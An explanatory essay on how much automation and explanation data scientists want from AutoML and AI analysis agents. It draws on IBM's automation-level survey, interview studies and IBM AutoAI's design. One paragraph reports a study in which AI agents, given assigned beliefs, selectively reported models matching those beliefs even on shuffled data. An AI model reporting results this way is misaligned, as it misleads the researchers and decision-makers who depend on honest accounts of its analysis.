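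Even so, looking at the data did not always help. The agent flagged some unusually large cells for one scientist, U4, who examined them in the image viewer and decided that they were "just big cells", as one finds in some tissues. In fact, the agent had drawn the cell boundaries with a method that didn't suit the tissue. After the session, U4 named large cells as a reason to question a result, but during it had used knowledge of tissue to explain them away.

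In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, and 22 reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. This suggests that the biologists' caution is far from universal, although summaries of papers are not predictive models.

Even a careful reader of a finished report can miss its main problem, which is how the reported result was chosen. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The agents tended to report results that matched their assigned belief, even when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real link.

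Most of these analyses looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160. Human experts judged a sample of 40, and 31 of those passed with most of their judges' approval. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper would contain, so they did not see the other 99 models. AutoML users have an advantage here, because a leaderboard also lists the pipelines that lost. But of the 27 items that students ranked in the card-sorting task, knowing which types of model the tool had considered came 20th.

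Miao and colleagues propose having many agents analyse the same data, to see how unusual the reported result is among those that reasonable analyses could produce. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) instead recommends restricting the agent, in this case one that analyses A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. It argues that such an agent earns trust through validated tools, expert-vetted knowledge and a fixed report format, and that a company should set its launch criteria before it sees the results. The phone company could likewise decide in advance how many customers a discount has to keep, then try pipeline C on a small group before offering discounts to everyone.

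## How much control data scientists want, and what IBM's product gave them

A data scientist who only partly trusts an AutoML tool can still use it if she can check its choices and overrule them. In May 2020, Wang, Muller and colleagues surveyed people who work on data science projects about how much of that control they wanted to keep.

### Five levels of automation

The survey used a scale from L0 to L4, adapted partly from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The levels differ in who makes a decision and when, as feature engineering at the phone company shows:

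| Level | Who decides | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0: no automation | A person does the task. | She writes the code that divides support calls by months of membership. |
| L1: human-directed | A person chooses the method and its settings, and the software carries it out. | She picks a "ratio" function, selects the two columns and runs it. |
| L2: system-suggested, human-directed | The software proposes a method and settings, and a person approves or changes them before anything runs. | The tool proposes ten new columns. She deletes three, keeps "support calls per month" and six others, and then lets it run. |
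| L3: system-directed | The software runs by itself and reports its progress and results. A person can step in at any time. | The tool creates and tests columns while she watches. She can stop it to remove one. |
| L4: full automation | The software decides and does everything, with no person involved. | The tool creates the columns and goes straight on to building models. |

At L2 the tool runs nothing until the data scientist approves it, while at L3 it runs everything unless she stops it. So if the tool proposes a feature based on the leaked "final bill issued" column, at L3 it will use that feature unless she notices and stops it.

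These definitions come from the paper's appendix. The main text sometimes swaps L2 and L3. It also labels KAFE, a method for automated feature engineering, as L3, though KAFE seems to fit the appendix's definition of L2. KAFE searches Wikipedia for what a column means and can suggest new features, such as combining height and weight into body mass index. The data scientist then decides whether to use the suggestion.

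### What the survey found

The paper calls the company where the survey took place "ITCorp", presumably a pseudonym for IBM, since all eight authors worked at IBM Research and sent the survey to their own teammates. They also posted it in five Slack channels about data science, which had about 2,000 readers. Of the 239 people who responded, 217 qualified because they had worked on a data science project, and 75 of those finished the survey. Each person picked the project stages they had worked on, then gave the level of automation they had at each stage and the level they would prefer in future.

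Most respondents worked at L0. Averaged over the ten stages, 42% preferred L2, 22% preferred L3 and 14% preferred L4, and the remaining 22% preferred L0 or L1. So 78% wanted software that at least proposes what to do, but only 36% wanted software that acts without waiting for approval. L2 was the most common preference but not a majority, although the paper describes it as the choice of "most respondents".

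People wanted the most automation in feature engineering, model building and deployment. L4 had the most support in deployment, but even there it was not the most popular level. People in every role wanted less automation in working out what the client needs and in making decisions with the finished model. Wang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have found it hard to imagine automating these stages, because people do them almost entirely by hand today. If so, the answers partly reflect which tools respondents had seen.

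Preferences also varied by role. Data scientists mostly chose L2 or L3. The engineers who put models into service and maintain them wanted people involved at almost every stage, but a majority favoured full automation of deployment, a large part of their own job. Domain experts and supporting staff such as designers and salespeople generally wanted more automation than data scientists did, often L4 and otherwise at least L3.

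The evidence for that last pattern is thin, though the pattern is plausible, because someone who doesn't know what a hyperparameter is gains little from approving one. The paper's main example is that domain experts preferred L4 for model building. But the paper also reports that domain experts and supporting staff had not taken part in some stages, including model building. People answered only about stages they had worked on, so few domain experts, if any, can have expressed that preference.

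### Which explanations people wanted

The survey also asked what people would need to know if software automated a stage. Respondents rated the importance of five kinds of question:

- What can the system automate here?
- How does it do it?
- Why did it act this way and give this output?
- What if something changed in the task or the data?
- How confident is the system in its choice?

Questions about confidence ranked highest, and their most common rating was "extremely important" at most stages. "How" and "why" questions followed closely, and no kind of question had a typical rating below "moderately important" at any stage. "What if" questions mattered most in feature engineering and in refining a model after deployment, where people may want to compare alternatives before accepting a single recommendation.

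Survey respondents wanted the most explanation in feature engineering and deployment, two of the stages they most wanted to automate. This seems to conflict with a card-sorting task in the same group's trust study, where students ranked feature engineering 25th out of 27 kinds of information. The two studies differed in both participants and method. People sorting cards have to rank some items below others, whereas survey respondents can rate everything as extremely important. The survey ratings are therefore a poor guide to which explanations a designer should leave out when a screen can't fit them all.

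A confidence figure also helps only if it is accurate. A pipeline that relies on the "final bill issued" column would assign very high confidence to its predictions. A tool that used the held-out score to measure confidence in its choice of pipeline would report equally high confidence in that choice.

Expert data scientists wanted explanations the most, and citizen data scientists, who build models only occasionally, wanted them the least. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the citizen data scientists' projects had less at stake for the business. The finding casts some doubt on the researchers' earlier hope that explanations would make AutoML safer for novices.

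### Whether users have a reason to want full automation

The paper argues from these results that there is "no rationale from user needs for complete automation" of a project. This is largely right for the respondents as a group, because complete automation requires L4 at every stage, and every role wanted to keep the first stage, working out what the client needs, fairly manual.

The argument is weaker for individual stages. The engineers who wanted L4 for deployment had a reason based on user needs. A domain expert who cannot build a model any other way might have one too, and the paper accepts that such an expert may be satisfied with L4 in model building, given a suitable explanation. This fits the paper's milder claim, that full automation is not currently a priority for practitioners, better than its stronger one.

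Interviews outside IBM point to the same split between experts and others. For *Fits and Starts* (2021), Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed 29 analysts and managers at organisations from tiny consultancies to companies with over 50,000 employees. Both researchers worked at Tableau, which makes data visualisation software. Eight participants or their teams actively used AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but had no plans to use it. The study therefore drew on more practical experience than the IBM interviews, in which only five people had tried AutoML.

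One manager, P26, said people with strong technical skills wanted to customise everything, while citizen data scientists preferred more automation. Others feared what novices would do with AutoML. P05, a manager in retail, compared letting people use models they don't understand to "giving a loaded gun to a child" and would have restricted the tool to data scientists.

P29, a manager in telecommunications, gave the best argument on the other side. P29 said business analysts could make quick predictions themselves, and that experts with PhDs could always do better but were nearly always busy with bigger problems. "You can either do good or you can do nothing," P29 said. On this view, an analyst's automated model should often be compared with having no model rather than with an expert's work, which makes L4 more attractive. Its appeal still depends on how much damage errors can do, and a bad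 model for approving loans can do much more than a bad forecast of website visits.

Crisan and Fiore-Gartland concluded that most automation should work like cruise control, with a person steering the software but not directing each step. They also charted the level of automation they thought desirable for experts and for less technical workers at each step of a project. They based the chart on their interpretation of the interviews, not on measured preferences. Nearly all the participants were experts or managed them, and only one could count as a citizen data scientist, so most of what the study reports about novices is second-hand. *Whither AutoML?* (2021) likewise found human developers indispensable and recommended that tools keep them in the loop.

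None of this evidence clearly separates two reasons for wanting control. A data scientist may want L2 because she expects the software to make mistakes. If it stopped making them, she might be happy with L4. Or she may want L2 because she has to answer for the result, in which case better software would not change her mind. The IBM survey asked which level people would prefer without specifying how well the software would work, and most respondents had little automation in their current work to judge by. Wang and colleagues planned further research into people's reasons.

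### A wider survey in 2025

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers rated how much they would want an AI to do tasks from their own jobs, supposing it could do them completely. The average answer was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, even though workers had first considered whether they enjoyed the task and feared losing their job. Many workers are therefore willing to hand over whole tasks when asked to assume that the software can do them.

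The study also used a scale of human involvement that runs from H1, where the AI handles a task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose the middle level, H3, an equal partnership that does better than either side alone. The researchers also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, the same amount for 26.9%, and less for about a quarter.

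The survey asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, but the paper treats their answers as the level they wanted. That question is about what the software can do, and a worker could answer "a lot" and still want none. The results therefore can't confirm that people want involvement for its own sake.

Other answers suggest that doubts about the software explain part of the reluctance. When workers described how they might use AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% did not trust AI to be accurate, capable or reliable, and 23% feared that it would replace them. Better software should reduce the doubts about accuracy, but it could easily make the fear of replacement worse.

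Some of the tasks are close to data science. Statisticians rated their desire to automate the reporting of results in charts and tables at 4.5 out of 5 on average, one of the highest scores in the study. Logistics analysts averaged 4.3 for using analytic methods to predict and control operations, but only 1.5 for contacting vendors. Similarly, people in the IBM survey wanted more automation in technical stages than in dealing with clients. The task averages are weak evidence, though, because each comes from a small number of people, and differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings.

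The people who use a tool often don't choose it, so even a perfect survey of users would not settle how much automation a company adopts. I15, the IBM manager who expected to need fewer data scientists, had a reason to want L4 that the data scientists did not share. Employers can also want more control than users do. P01, a finance manager whom Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interviewed, described a very strict approval process for models with a financial impact. A data scientist at such a firm may have to work at L2 even if she would prefer L4.

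### How the studies relate to IBM AutoAI

IBM launched AutoAI in June 2019. The interview study came out as a preprint that September and in a journal in November, so the published paper cannot have shaped the first release. Its IBM authors could have passed on what they heard before publication, but this is not documented.

The product's design also isn't good evidence that the interviewees influenced it. IBM AutoAI's normal display is similar to the demo that Wang and colleagues showed them, which had a pipeline diagram and a leaderboard. But the demo already had these features, so the interviewees can't have been the source. Leaderboards were also common by then. Weidele and colleagues put one below their own chart to represent existing AutoML interfaces.

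The demo came closest to L3 on the later scale, since the software ran the search and reported its progress and results. Several people wanted more control. I7 asked whether users could make sure that certain features were always in the model. This matters when a doctor knows that a measurement belongs in a model even if the search finds a slightly better score without it. I3 thought that a tool simple enough for everyone would give users less flexibility. In the AutoAIViz test, two of the ten data scientists wanted to fine-tune the process themselves, for example through code.

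Few interviewees said they had to see the code to trust the tool. The researchers themselves proposed that users should be able to modify the code behind a pipeline. They wanted data scientists to have full control over the final choices.

AutoAI is now part of watsonx.ai, IBM's current platform for building AI. IBM's documentation describes controls that partly meet these requests. Users can choose which columns an experiment includes, and they can save a pipeline as a notebook, then read and edit its code. Choosing columns gives I7 only part of what they asked for, because including a column in the search does not guarantee that the model will use it. The notebook comes close to what the researchers proposed, but it lets a data scientist change a pipeline after the search has finished, whereas L2 would let her approve the plan beforehand.

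A feature that matches an earlier request was not necessarily added because of it. IBM's product team could easily have decided to export pipelines as notebooks without hearing about the interviews, because IBM was already building its own data science infrastructure around notebooks in 2019, according to the interview paper.

There is better evidence that the researchers could have influenced the technology. Horst Samulowitz, who co-wrote both the interview study and the survey, had been publishing on automated feature engineering since 2016. Dakuo Wang co-wrote a 2019 paper on how to configure AutoML pipelines. Samulowitz, Wang and Muller also helped write a two-page paper from 2020, "AutoAI: Automating the End-to-End AI Lifecycle with Humans-in-the-Loop". Wang and colleagues later cited it as an example of gathering requirements through a form, which could let people without technical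 skills steer an AutoML system.

Some of the people who studied users also worked on the technology and had the opportunity to apply what they learned. But the group used the name "AutoAI" broadly, so a paper with that name in its title may not be about the product. Crediting the studies with a particular feature would require a design document or an account from the product team that connects the two.

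Weidele and colleagues built their chart, AutoAIViz, into what they called an existing AutoAI platform. This sounds like IBM's product, though the reference they give for the platform seems to be the interview study, which describes only a demo. In the 2021 survey paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had not seen AutoAIViz or ATMSeer, a similar tool for following and adjusting an AutoML search, go beyond a prototype. Wang and Muller had both worked on AutoAIViz, so they would probably have known if IBM had added it to the product by then.
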